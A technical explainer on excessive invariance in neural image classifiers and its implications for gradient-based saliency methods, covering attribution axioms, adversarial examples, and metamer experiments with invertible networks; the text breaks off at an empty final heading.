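# Excessive invariance in neural networks and what it does to gradient-based explanations

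## Image classifiers, input gradients and saliency maps

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a probability for each of a fixed list of classes, such as "gazelle" or "fireboat". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Nobody can tell why a network gave a particular answer by reading its weights, so researchers have developed methods for explaining single predictions. A gradient-based explanation uses derivatives of the network's output to give each pixel an attribution, a score for how much it mattered, and displays the scores as a saliency map, in which brighter pixels have higher scores. Trained classifiers also suffer from excessive invariance, which means they can give the same output for images that people see as entirely different. How much this weakness undermines saliency maps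 depends on what the maps compute.

### From pixels to probabilities

A network receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, has three colour values per pixel and so 150,528 numbers, which together form a vector $x$ with entries $x_i$. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write the typical network as a chain of layers:

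$$f(x) = W^m\phi(W^{m-1}\phi(\dots\phi(W^1x+b^1)\dots)+b^{m-1})+b^m$$

Each $W$ is a matrix of weights, each $b$ is a vector of constants, and $\phi$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Convolutional layers, which slide the same small filters across the whole image, also fit this formula.

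The last layer produces the logits, one raw score $S_c(x)$ for each class $c$. The activations of the layer before it form the representation. Each logit is a weighted sum of the representation plus a constant, so two images with the same representation always have the same logits. In many networks, different representations can also produce the same logits. This is possible in the network used in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) because its representation has 4,096 numbers and it has only 1,000 logits.

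The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities:

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

Adding the same number to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change.

Training adjusts the weights to lower the cross-entropy loss, which for one image is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the labelled class. The loss is close to zero whenever that probability is close to one, regardless of which image features the network used.

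### What one entry of the gradient means

The input gradient of a logit is the vector of its partial derivatives $\partial S_c/\partial x_i$, one for each input value. Each entry is the rate at which the logit changes when that one value changes and the others stay fixed. If the entry is 3, raising the value by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.03. If it is zero, a tiny change in that value has no first-order effect on the logit.

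Simonyan and colleagues justified reading importance from these numbers by starting with a linear classifier, $S_c(x) = w^Tx + b$, where the size of each weight in $w$ measures how strongly its pixel affects the class score. A deep network is highly nonlinear, but close to a given image a linear function approximates it well, and the weights of that function are the input gradient. The approximation can be badly wrong far from the image.

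An input's derivative also differs from its contribution to the output. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a model that predicts capital from two investments, $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so an extra euro adds more to the total if it goes into the second investment. Yet for someone who holds 1,000 euros in the first and 10 in the second, the first contributes 1,050 euros to the total and the second only 100. Both rankings are correct, because the derivatives measure the effect of adding a euro and the contributions measure how much of the current total each investment supplies.

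Gradients also depend on whether the output is a logit or a probability. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) point out in *Not Just a Black Box* that an input with the same weight in every logit has no effect on the probabilities, because softmax cancels it. The derivative of each logit with respect to such an input can be large, while the derivative of each probability is zero. To correct for this, they subtract the average weight across classes before computing scores, which leaves the predictions unchanged.

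### From gradients to saliency maps

The plain gradient map takes the absolute value of each derivative, $|\partial S_c/\partial x_i|$, and for a colour image keeps the largest of the three values at each pixel. It requires only one backward pass. Simonyan and colleagues expected the bright pixels to lie on the object, and tested this by using the maps to draw boxes around objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With five guesses per image, their method failed on 46.4 percent of the test images. The winner of that year's contest, which was trained with location labels, failed on 29.9 percent. The gradient of a network trained only on class labels therefore contains some information about where the object is, although a map can highlight the right object without identifying what the network used there.

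Plain maps look noisy, with bright specks scattered over the background. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the derivatives fluctuate over tiny distances. They moved an image gradually towards a copy with noise too faint for a person to see, and the derivatives for a single pixel swung sharply along the way, while the network classified every intermediate image correctly. Their method, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient maps of $n$ noisy copies of the image:

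$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} M_c(x+\epsilon_j), \qquad \epsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

Here $M_c$ is the gradient map and $\sigma$ sets the noise strength. Noise of 10 to 20 percent of the image's range of values gave the clearest maps, and using more than 50 copies changed little. Smilkov and colleagues judged clarity by eye, since no true map exists for comparison, and they left open the possibility that the specks in plain maps are faithful to the network. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that the average of the signed gradients is exactly the gradient of a smoothed version of the network's function. SmoothGrad therefore describes a slightly different function from the one that made the prediction. The equality no longer holds in versions that take absolute values before averaging.

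Gradient times input is the product

$$x_i \cdot \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

and moves from rates towards contributions. Shrikumar and colleagues describe it as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. The multiplication has an awkward side effect when zero encodes black. As Smilkov and colleagues observe, the map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball, even if the network recognises it correctly.

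All these methods rely on derivatives at or very near the image, so they can miss a feature whose effect has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the one-variable example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although the variable accounts for the whole difference between $f(2)$ and $f(0)$.

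Their solution, Integrated Gradients, adds up derivatives along a straight line from a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for the absence of any content, to the actual input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \partial_i F\big(z(t)\big)\,dt, \qquad z(t) = (1-t)\,x' + t\,x$$

$F$ is the output to be explained, $\partial_i F$ is its derivative with respect to the $i$-th input value, and $z(t)$ is the point a fraction $t$ of the way from the baseline to the input. For images the usual baseline is a black picture. In practice a computer replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points. In the one-variable example with baseline 0, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the integral is one half and the attribution is $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, the full change in the function. This is an instance of completeness, the property that the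 attributions sum to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions, but how that sum is divided among the inputs depends on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey consider the function $x_1x_2$ at the point $(1,1)$. Each variable receives one half when the baseline is $(0,0)$, but the second variable receives everything when it is $(1,0)$. Any pixel that has the baseline's value receives zero, so a black baseline leaves the black ball dark here too.

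Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses gradients at the last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels. This layer produces a stack of feature maps, coarse grids (14 by 14 in the networks the paper describes) that each show where in the image one learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM differentiates the logit with respect to every cell of a feature map and averages the derivatives to get a single weight for that map. It then adds up the weighted maps, replaces negative values with zero and enlarges the result to the size of the image. This produces a smooth patch of colour over a region, with no fine detail.

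### Two requirements for an attribution method

There is no independent record of which pixels mattered, so researchers often judge attribution methods by axioms, properties that any reasonable attribution should have. One axiom, which Sundararajan and colleagues call Sensitivity(b), addresses ignored content directly by requiring zero attribution for any input the function does not depend on at all.

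The plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad all assign zero to a pixel $x_i$ if the function never depends on it. This is because the derivative with respect to $x_i$ is then zero at every possible image, and multiplying that zero by a pixel value, integrating it along a path or averaging it over noisy copies gives zero again.

Grad-CAM can violate the axiom. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a network on ImageNet with some weights fixed at zero, so that the bottom 54 rows of pixels, 24 percent of the image, could not influence the output. The network still placed the correct class among its top five predictions for 87.0 percent of images, compared with 90.4 percent for a version without the restriction. They then made 200 test pictures, each with one animal above the bottom strip and another of the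 same kind inside it. Grad-CAM highlighted the strip, where the map's norm was on average about 22 percent of the norm of the whole map. This happens because Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight. If a pattern raises the class score when it appears in the upper part of the image, its map gets a positive weight, and Grad-CAM applies that weight wherever the pattern occurs, including places that the later layers do not use. A variant called HiResCAM multiplies derivatives and activations cell by cell, and its map was exactly zero in the strip.

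The axiom constrains attributions very little in ordinary networks. It applies only to inputs that have no effect on the output for any possible image, and few pixels meet that condition in a normally trained classifier. A method can therefore satisfy the axiom and still give a large attribution to a pixel that is irrelevant to one particular prediction, or to the predicted class on all realistic images.

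The other requirement, implementation invariance, is that two networks that give equal outputs for all inputs must receive identical attributions, even if they are built differently. Methods that use only input gradients meet it, because the gradient depends only on the function the network computes. Grad-CAM can fail it, because it reads an internal layer, and two networks can compute the same function with different internal layers. Two networks that agree on every photograph in a test set may still disagree on other inputs, in which case the axiom does not require their maps to match.

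| Method | Completeness | Zero for unused inputs | Implementation invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gradient times input | For linear functions | Yes | Yes |
| Integrated Gradients | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SmoothGrad | No | Yes | Yes |
| Grad-CAM | No | Not in general | Not in general |

### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

Attackers can also use input gradients to fool classifiers. A sensitivity-based adversarial example is an image changed slightly so that its predicted class changes but its correct label stays the same. The linear approximation explains why a small change can be enough. If an attacker shifts every input value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises a chosen logit, the logit grows by roughly $\epsilon\sum_i|\partial S_c/\partial x_i|$. Suppose the derivatives have an average size of 0.01 and each value, on a scale from 0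 to 1, moves by 0.01, which a person would hardly notice. Over 150,528 values, the logit then rises by about 15, which multiplies the odds of that class by more than three million if the other logits don't change.

Adversarial training is the standard defence. It replaces the ordinary loss $L$ with the worst loss that a small change $\delta$ can cause:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

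Here $\theta$ is the weights and $y$ is the label. At each step, a search finds a change within the limit $\epsilon$ that raises the loss, and training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered image. The result is a robust network, as opposed to a standard network, which is trained on unaltered images. The method deliberately trains the network to ignore certain changes, and its formula assumes that the correct label stays the same throughout the neighbourhood of each training image.

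According to Taimeskhanov and colleagues, people usually assume that the network used the highlighted areas of a saliency map for its prediction. Someone who finds a bright patch over a gazelle's head will naturally suppose that the head, as a person sees it, led to the answer "gazelle". But if the network ignores much of what a person sees in an image, it is unclear what anyone can conclude from a bright region.

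## When invariance is useful and when it is excessive

A classifier is invariant to a change in its input if its output stays the same. Every useful classifier is invariant to many changes, because thousands of different photographs should all be classified as "gazelle". Invariance is excessive when it extends to changes that alter the correct answer. A precise definition must therefore specify both which inputs get the same output and which inputs should.

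### Preimages

The preimage of an image $x$ is the set of all inputs that give the same result as $x$ at some chosen stage of the network. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), the paper that gave the problem its name, considers three stages. If $F_i$ is the network up to layer $i$, $F$ the function that computes the logits and $D$ the predicted class, the preimages nest:

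$$\{x^*: F_i(x^*)=F_i(x)\}\;\subseteq\;\{x^*: F(x^*)=F(x)\}\;\subseteq\;\{x^*: D(x^*)=D(x)\}$$

If two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, they also produce the same logits and therefore the same predicted class. But inputs with the same predicted class can have different logits, as two photographs of gazelles usually do.

*Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) defines the level set for class $j$ and confidence $p$ as all inputs for which the network gives class $j$ a probability of exactly $p$. The level set through $x$ contains the whole logit preimage of $x$. If $p$ is above one half, the level set also lies inside the preimage of the predicted class, because no other class can then have a higher probability.

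Counting dimensions shows roughly how large these sets are. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels can vary in 150,528 independent directions, and each number that must stay fixed removes at most one of them.

| What stays the same | Numbers held fixed | Directions left near a typical image |
|---|---|---|
| A representation of 4,096 activations | 4,096 | At least 146,432 |
| All 1,000 ImageNet logits | 1,000 | At least 149,528 |
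| All 1,000 probabilities | 999, because they sum to one | At least 149,529 |
| The confidence in one class | 1 | At least 150,527 |
| The predicted class | None | 150,528 |

A ReLU network has some invariance that no training method can remove. The network divides the space of images into regions and computes a linear function $A_Px+b_P$ in each. The matrix $A_P$ has 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns, so at least 149,528 independent vectors $v$ satisfy $A_Pv=0$. Moving the image along any of these vectors leaves every logit exactly unchanged until the image crosses into another region.

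A network can lose information long before the logits. In *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks*, Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues (2018) trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. Its first layer had 100 ReLU units, and they found a "3", a "6" and a "4" that produced identical activations in all of them. In a second network, with 3,500 units in the first layer, the invariance varied from digit to digit. When a digit activated 784 or more units, no other input produced the same activations, but when it activated fewer than 723, the set of inputs sharing its activations was always unbounded.

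### Gradients and level sets

The input gradient of an output is perpendicular to that output's level set. To see why, let $g$ be any differentiable output, such as the confidence in one class, and let $\gamma(t)$ be a smooth path of images that stays inside a level set where $g$ equals $c$. Then $g(\gamma(t))=c$ at every point of the path, so its derivative is zero, and the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,g(\gamma(t))=\nabla g(\gamma(t))\cdot\gamma'(t)=0$$

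Here $\gamma'(t)$ is the direction in which the image changes. The same holds for every path in the level set, so the gradient is perpendicular to all directions within the set. Where the gradient is not zero, the level set is a smooth surface with one dimension fewer than the space of images. Sensitivity-based attacks move roughly along the gradient. Balasubramanian and colleagues moved in directions perpendicular to it, from one photograph towards another, while the confidence stayed high.

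A change perpendicular to the gradient can still involve pixels with large derivatives. Suppose two pixels have derivatives of 3 and 1. Raising the first by 0.01 adds 0.03 to the output, and lowering the second by 0.03 subtracts 0.03. Each pixel affects the output on its own, but the combined change has no first-order effect. The cancellation is only local, because a straight step leaves a curved level set, with an error that grows as the square of the step size.

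### Insensitivity without exact invariance

A network can also respond to a change so weakly that the response hardly matters. Linear algebra describes this with singular values. Any square matrix $A$ factors as $U\Sigma V^T$, where $U$ and $V$ preserve lengths and $\Sigma$ is diagonal. Its diagonal entries $\sigma_i$, the singular values, are the factors by which $A$ stretches a set of perpendicular directions. With $z=V^Tv$, a change $v$ in the input produces a change in the output of squared length

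$$\|Av\|^2=\sum_i\sigma_i^2z_i^2,\qquad \sigma_{\min}\|v\|\le\|Av\|\le\sigma_{\max}\|v\|$$

Suppose the condition number, $\kappa=\sigma_{\max}/\sigma_{\min}$, is 10,000. If the most sensitive direction has a factor of 1, the least sensitive has a factor of 0.0001, so a large change along it barely affects the output. Rescaling the matrix to raise the smallest factor to 1 also raises the largest to 10,000, so tiny changes along the most sensitive direction have enormous effects. Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that an ill-conditioned map must be very insensitive in some directions or very sensitive in others.

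The argument assumes a fixed condition number, which training can change. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) points out that the largest singular value of a general matrix doesn't determine the smallest. Training can therefore reduce a network's greatest sensitivity without making it less sensitive in other directions. The map from 150,528 pixel values to 1,000 logits also has input directions with no first-order effect on the logits, whatever its other singular values are.

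Real networks tend to be badly conditioned. *Neural Expansion* (2026) examines how the representation responds to small input changes in a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, each with 3,072 values. Only 10 to 15 singular values were clearly above zero. Removing exact invariance from the hidden layers doesn't fix the poor conditioning. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, built an ImageNet classifier in which every step before the final averaging and projection onto the classes can be undone exactly. It misclassified 26.7 percent of images, against 24.7 percent for an ordinary network of similar size, so high accuracy doesn't require earlier layers to discard information. Yet the inverse was extremely sensitive in many directions, so large changes to an image along matching directions changed the hidden activations very little.

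None of these numbers measures whether insensitivity is useful or harmful. Moving an input along a direction with a singular value of zero might slightly change the lighting, or it might turn a 3 into a 6.

### Semantic and nuisance changes

Researchers usually want invariance because much of what varies between photographs is irrelevant to the label. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017) defines a nuisance as a variable that is statistically independent of the label, and calls a representation sufficient if it keeps all the image's information about the label. According to *A Separation Principle for Control in the Age of Deep Learning* (2017), a sufficient representation is maximally insensitive to nuisances exactly when it is minimal, meaning that it keeps as little other information about the image as possible. On this account, a network becomes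 insensitive to nuisances by discarding information.

Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, looked for the changes that ImageNet classifiers tolerate. They searched for images that differed as much as possible from a reference at one stage of the network while roughly preserving the response of one class unit. Maximising the difference in pixels mostly changed brightness and contrast. Maximising it in the middle layers mainly changed texture, and maximising it in late layers changed pose. People would want a classifier to tolerate most changes in brightness or pose.

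Excessive invariance concerns single images, however, whereas statistical independence is a property of a whole dataset. The standard for single images is an oracle $\mathcal{O}$ that gives the correct label for any input, in practice a person or a panel of people. A change $\Delta$ to an image $x$ is semantic if $\mathcal{O}(x+\Delta)\ne\mathcal{O}(x)$, and a nuisance change otherwise.

The two notions of nuisance can conflict. If most gazelles in a dataset stand on grass, the grass carries information about the label, so it is not a nuisance in the statistical sense. But a gazelle on sand is still a gazelle, so replacing the grass with sand is a nuisance change for the oracle. A classifier that relies on the grass can do well on the dataset and still respond to changes it should ignore.

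Jacobsen and colleagues define an invariance-based adversarial example with an output $G$, which may be a layer's activations, the logits or the predicted class. An input $x^*$ is such an example for $x$ if an algorithm created it from $x$ and

$$G(x^*)=G(x)\quad\text{and}\quad\mathcal{O}(x^*)\ne\mathcal{O}(x)$$

Under this definition, excessive invariance is a classifier's failure to respond to a semantic change in its input. In a sensitivity-based example, the input's meaning stays the same but $G$ changes by more than a chosen amount. Jacobsen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a classifier that gives the same answer for every input. It has no sensitivity-based examples because its output never changes, but every semantic change produces an invariance-based one.

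Whether an invariance is excessive therefore depends on the task as well as on the network. *On Uncertainty Calibration for Equivariant Functions* (2025) reports an experiment on spiral-shaped clouds of points in three dimensions, which compared an unrestricted network with one that could not use a point's height. The experiment kept both networks' designs fixed and changed only the relation between height and label, varying the share of the data for which ignoring height was correct from none to all. The restricted network's accuracy rose with that share, while the unrestricted network's accuracy stayed roughly level.

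### Hard cases for the definition

Whether a translation is a nuisance or a semantic change depends on the size of the shift and on the task. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* uses translation as an example of a nuisance, and moving a gazelle ten pixels to the left doesn't change the label "gazelle". But moving it out of the frame does, and if the task is to say which half of the picture contains the animal, even a small shift can change the correct answer. The oracle therefore has to judge each changed image individually rather than approve whole types of change.

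Whether a model should be invariant to occlusion, the other example in that paper, depends on what is hidden. A grey patch over a fireboat's hull doesn't change the correct label as long as enough of the boat is visible. In a photograph of a gazelle beside a zebra, a patch over the labelled animal could change the correct label. If the patch covers the whole image, no label in the list is correct.

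Whether a change is semantic can also depend on who is judging. When one breed of dog replaces a similar one, an expert sees a semantic change, but a layperson sees the same dog in a slightly different photograph. A network that gives both breeds the same output is therefore excessively invariant by the expert's standard but not by the layperson's. The definition is still usable, but anyone who calls a network excessively invariant has to specify the oracle. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) used a panel for its experiments with altered digits, and counted a label as changed only if more than 70 percent of the panel agreed on a new one.

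Some images have no correct class label. Tramèr and colleagues let the oracle assign these to a "garbage class", $\bot$, and require the new label of an invariance-based adversarial example to be a real class. This excludes a very large number of inputs. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and adjusted it until a network gave a chosen class a probability above 90 percent. For a standard ImageNet network, the resulting inputs varied substantially along more than 130,000 of the 150,528 dimensions, whereas natural images of a class varied along about 20. Nearly all of these inputs still looked like noise. They show how much of the input space a network can confidently assign to one class, but they are not invariance-based adversarial examples, because noise doesn't belong to another real class.

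### The same error from two starting images

A misclassified image can count as an invariance-based or a sensitivity-based example, depending on the starting image. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* describes this as a change of reference. For example, in a synthetic task that Jacobsen and colleagues studied, the inputs are points in 500 dimensions that lie on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. The label is which sphere the point is on. The classifier computes a point's distance from the centre but leaves out ten coordinates. Those ten usually account for only about 2 percent of the squared distance, so the classifier is almost always right.

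Suppose the classifier labels a point "outer" when the distance it computes exceeds 1.15. Take a point $x^*$ whose 490 visible coordinates have length 1 and whose ten ignored coordinates have length 0.83. Its true distance from the centre is $\sqrt{1^2+0.83^2}\approx1.3$, so it belongs to the outer sphere, but the classifier computes a distance of 1 and labels it "inner".

Whether $x^*$ is an invariance-based or a sensitivity-based example depends on the starting point. If we start from the point on the inner sphere that has the same visible coordinates and zeros in the other ten, $x^*$ is an invariance-based example, because the correct label changes and the prediction does not. If we start from a point on the outer sphere whose visible coordinates have length 1.3, it is a sensitivity-based example, because the prediction changes and the correct label does not. When the visible coordinates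 point the same way, the distances from $x^*$ to these starting points are 0.83 and 0.88, and neither description is clearly more natural.

The same reasoning applies to any misclassified image if changes can be of any size. If the network classifies a picture of a dog as a goose, the picture is an invariance-based example relative to every correctly classified goose and a sensitivity-based example relative to every correctly classified dog. Both types of test are still necessary. In the sphere task, a point on the inner sphere can never have a visible length above 1, so sensitivity-based attacks on inner points always fail. Invariance-based attacks on outer points fail for the same reason, so testing only these two combinations would reveal no weakness.

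### The objection that any error counts

Tramèr and colleagues saw a problem with this freedom. If $G$ is the predicted class and the change can be of any size, an attacker who starts with an 8 only needs to find an ordinary digit of another class that the network misclassifies as an 8. Requiring that an algorithm create $x^*$ does little to prevent this, because a program that searches a test set is also an algorithm. On ImageNet, where the ordinary network in the *i-RevNet* comparison misclassified about a quarter of the images, such examples would be common, and "excessive invariance" would just mean misclassification.

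One fix is to require equal logits or equal activations. An ordinary misclassified photograph shares a predicted class with many correctly classified ones, but it is extremely unlikely to share all 1,000 logits with any of them. If two images do match at this level, no later step can distinguish them, however different they look to a person.

Tramèr and colleagues chose the other repair and limited the size of the change. They keep the predicted class as the output and require $\|x^*-x\|\le\varepsilon$, which rules out most unrelated photographs. This limit depends on how distance is measured, and simple measures match human judgement poorly. In one of their illustrations, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the pixels by the same overall amount as adding random noise to the photograph.

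The repairs also differ in how much the network's output may change. Suppose someone alters a 3 into a 5 within the limit, and the network's confidence in "3" drops from 99 to 51 percent. This counts as excessive invariance under the bounded definition but not under the requirement of equal logits, which would leave every probability unchanged.

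## Different images with identical logits: the experiments of Jacobsen and colleagues

Counting dimensions shows that an enormous number of inputs share any given set of logits, but not what those inputs look like. They could all be faint variations of one photograph, or meaningless static. To find out, Jacobsen and colleagues built a classifier that they could run backwards, from logits to images. They used it to construct pictures that looked like one image but had exactly the logits of another. They attributed this excessive invariance to the training loss, and proposed a different loss that reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

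### A classifier that runs backwards

The classifier is a fully invertible RevNet, or fi-RevNet. It extends the i-RevNet, which discards information only in its final averaging and projection onto the classes. It also uses parts from Glow, an invertible network that generates images.

Networks of this family owe their invertibility to coupling blocks. The simplest kind, as Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, write it, splits the activations into two parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and computes

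$$y_1=x_1,\qquad y_2=x_2+t(x_1)$$

Here $t$ is a small ordinary network. The output still contains $x_1$, so we can compute $t(x_1)$ again and subtract it from $y_2$ to recover $x_2$. If $x_1=3$, $x_2=5$ and $t(3)=2$, the block returns 3 and 7, and $7-2$ gives back the 5. This doesn't require inverting $t$, so $t$ can be as complicated as the designer likes. Later blocks divide the activations differently, so every part eventually changes.

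A network made only of invertible steps maps each image $x$ to a code $F(x)$ with as many numbers as the image. Every code also belongs to exactly one input. In the fi-RevNet the first $C$ entries of the code, one for each class, serve as the logits. Jacobsen and colleagues call them $z_s$ and the rest of the code $z_n$:

$$F(x)=(z_s,\,z_n)$$

Softmax turns $z_s$ into probabilities, and the classifier does not use $z_n$. For a 224 by 224 pixel colour image and the 1,000 ImageNet classes, $z_n$ has 149,528 entries, more than 99 percent of the code.

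The design reduces accuracy slightly. The fi-RevNet's top-1 error on ImageNet, the share of images for which the highest-scoring class is wrong, was 29.5 percent. VGG-19 and ResNet-18 have similar error rates, at 28.7 and 30.4 percent, while the larger ResNet-50 does better at 24.7 percent. The fi-RevNet's failures therefore can't be explained by a failure to learn the task.

A network that is invertible in theory may not be exactly invertible on a computer with limited precision. Behrmann and colleagues trained invertible classifiers on CIFAR-10 with two types of coupling block. With the additive blocks above, the networks could reconstruct their inputs with a small error. Affine blocks also multiply $x_2$ by a factor that depends on $x_1$, and inverting them means dividing by that factor, which can be tiny. The affine network's smallest singular value fell to about $2\times10^{-12}$ and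 its reconstructions broke down completely. Its test accuracy was still 89.1 percent, close to the additive network's 89.7 percent, so a broken inverse can't be detected from accuracy. Adding a penalty on unstable steps during training fixed the problem without reducing accuracy. One can check any single reconstructed image by running it forward through the network and comparing the logits.

### Metameric sampling

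A metamer is an input that differs from another yet produces the same response in a given system. The word comes from the study of colour vision, where two physically different lights can look identical. Jacobsen and colleagues' method for producing metamers, metameric sampling, needs two images. Suppose $x$ is a photograph of a gazelle with code $(z_s,z_n)$, and $\tilde x$ is a photograph of a fireboat with code $(\tilde z_s,\tilde z_n)$. The method joins the gazelle's logits to the unused part of the fireboat's code and inverts the result:

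$$x_{\text{met}}=F^{-1}(z_s,\,\tilde z_n)$$

Running $x_{\text{met}}$ forward returns the code $(z_s,\tilde z_n)$, so all 1,000 of its logits exactly equal the gazelle's. Constructing $x_{\text{met}}$ requires no search.

Jacobsen and colleagues found that metamers on ImageNet looked like the image that supplied $z_n$. In this example, $x_{\text{met}}$ would show a fireboat, but the network would return the same class probabilities as for the gazelle image. If the logits captured everything in the image that bears on its class, and $z_n$ captured only such things as pose, lighting and background, $x_{\text{met}}$ would instead show a gazelle, perhaps in the fireboat's light. The same happened with handwritten digits from MNIST, where a metamer with the logits of one digit clearly showed another. These pictures are invariance-based adversarial examples at the level of the logits.

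The experiment shows that $z_n$, the unused part of the fi-RevNet's code, contains enough class information to determine what a person sees. Although $z_n$ makes up 99 percent of the code, its size alone doesn't explain why the picture resembles the image that supplied it. A network could encode the identity of the main object in a few numbers and use the other hundred thousand for texture and position. In such a network, a picture of a gazelle would still show a gazelle after $z_n$ was exchanged.

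The result has two limits. First, only the logits are guaranteed to match. Inversion always returns a list of numbers, but those numbers may not form a natural-looking picture, and some may fall outside the range a screen can display. Second, the new label is judged by eye. The paper prints rows of metamers between the images that supplied the two halves of the code, so the reader can see which one each metamer resembles. This is persuasive for the printed examples, but it is weaker support for the abstract's claim that one can manipulate the class-specific content of almost any image.

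### What carries over to ordinary networks

An ordinary network has no inverse and no separate list of numbers that it leaves unused, so Jacobsen and colleagues tested one with a search instead of inversion. They took a ResNet-152, a standard ImageNet classifier with 152 layers, and used gradient descent to adjust the pixels of one image, reducing the mean squared difference between its logits and those of another. The results were much the same as before, with each image showing the content of one photograph but having nearly the same logits as another.

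Ordinary networks have the same problem as invertible ones. They too have large sets of inputs with equal logits, and the search shows that a ResNet-152 gives nearly equal logits to pictures that no person would confuse.

Other parts of the result become approximate or disappear. With a search, the logits match closely, but a small difference usually remains, and a later processing step could in principle respond to it. Inversion also provides a metamer for every pair of images, whereas a search provides one example at a time, and a failed search doesn't prove that no metamer exists. Most importantly, the fi-RevNet shows that the class information is still in the code and that the classifier doesn't use it. In a ResNet-152, the information may have disappeared in an early layer or survived until the last one, and matching logits don't show which.

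The search also does not separate invariance from sensitivity. It starts from the fireboat and may need only a faint change to reach the gazelle's logits. The result is then both an invariance-based example relative to the gazelle and an ordinary sensitivity-based attack on the fireboat. The ResNet-152 experiment could therefore succeed on any network that is vulnerable to small perturbations, so it is not separate evidence of a second weakness. It does show that such a perturbation can make all the logits, not just the winning class's, match those of an unrelated image.

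### Spheres, where a formula gives the label

*Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) introduced the two-sphere task, in which a network classifies points from concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. A point's distance from the centre determines its label, so nobody has to judge whether the label has changed, as they do with photographs. A ReLU network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. A deliberate search still found errors, at an average distance of only 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. In some directions, the network confidently classified points more than 2 from the centre as belonging to the inner sphere.

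A simpler network from the same paper shows how such accuracy and such errors can go together. It squares its hidden activations and adds them up, and after a rotation of the coordinates its output becomes

$$\hat y(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{500}\alpha_i z_i^2-1$$

where a positive value means "outer sphere". Here $z_i$ is the point's $i$-th rotated coordinate and $\alpha_i$ is the weight that the network gives to it. Consider a point on the outer sphere that lies entirely along one axis, so that $z_i=1.3$ and the other coordinates are zero. The network classifies it correctly only if $\alpha_i$ exceeds $1/1.3^2\approx0.59$. If $\alpha_i$ is zero, the network ignores that direction altogether. By the same reasoning, a value above 1 causes errors on the inner sphere. The network is perfect only if all 500 weights lie between 0.59 and 1.

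After the network was trained on a million points, 325 of its 500 weights lay outside this range, yet it made no errors on 20 million random points. A random point spreads its length over all 500 coordinates, so the sum gives the correct class as long as the weights average about 0.8 and don't vary too much. Random tests can therefore miss individual weights that are badly wrong.

Jacobsen and colleagues trained a fi-RevNet to separate two spheres in 100 dimensions with radii of 1 and 10, which leaves a wide gap between the classes. They then plotted its decision boundary in flat slices through the space. In a slice through two random data points, the boundary separated the two radii. In a slice through a data point and its metamer it did not, so a point could move from one sphere's radius to the other's without changing the prediction. They also trained a second classifier that saw only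 $z_n$. It didn't show the same weakness in its part of the space, so $z_n$ contained the information about the radius that the first classifier had missed.

The invariance in this experiment cannot come from having too few hidden units, because a fi-RevNet preserves all 100 input dimensions. Its logits are still insensitive to some of the evidence. *Adversarial Attack Type I* (2018), a paper from the same autumn, describes a sphere classifier that does have too few units. It receives 100 numbers but has only 90 hidden units, so its architecture forces it to miss ten dimensions.

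### Why lowering the loss leaves evidence unused

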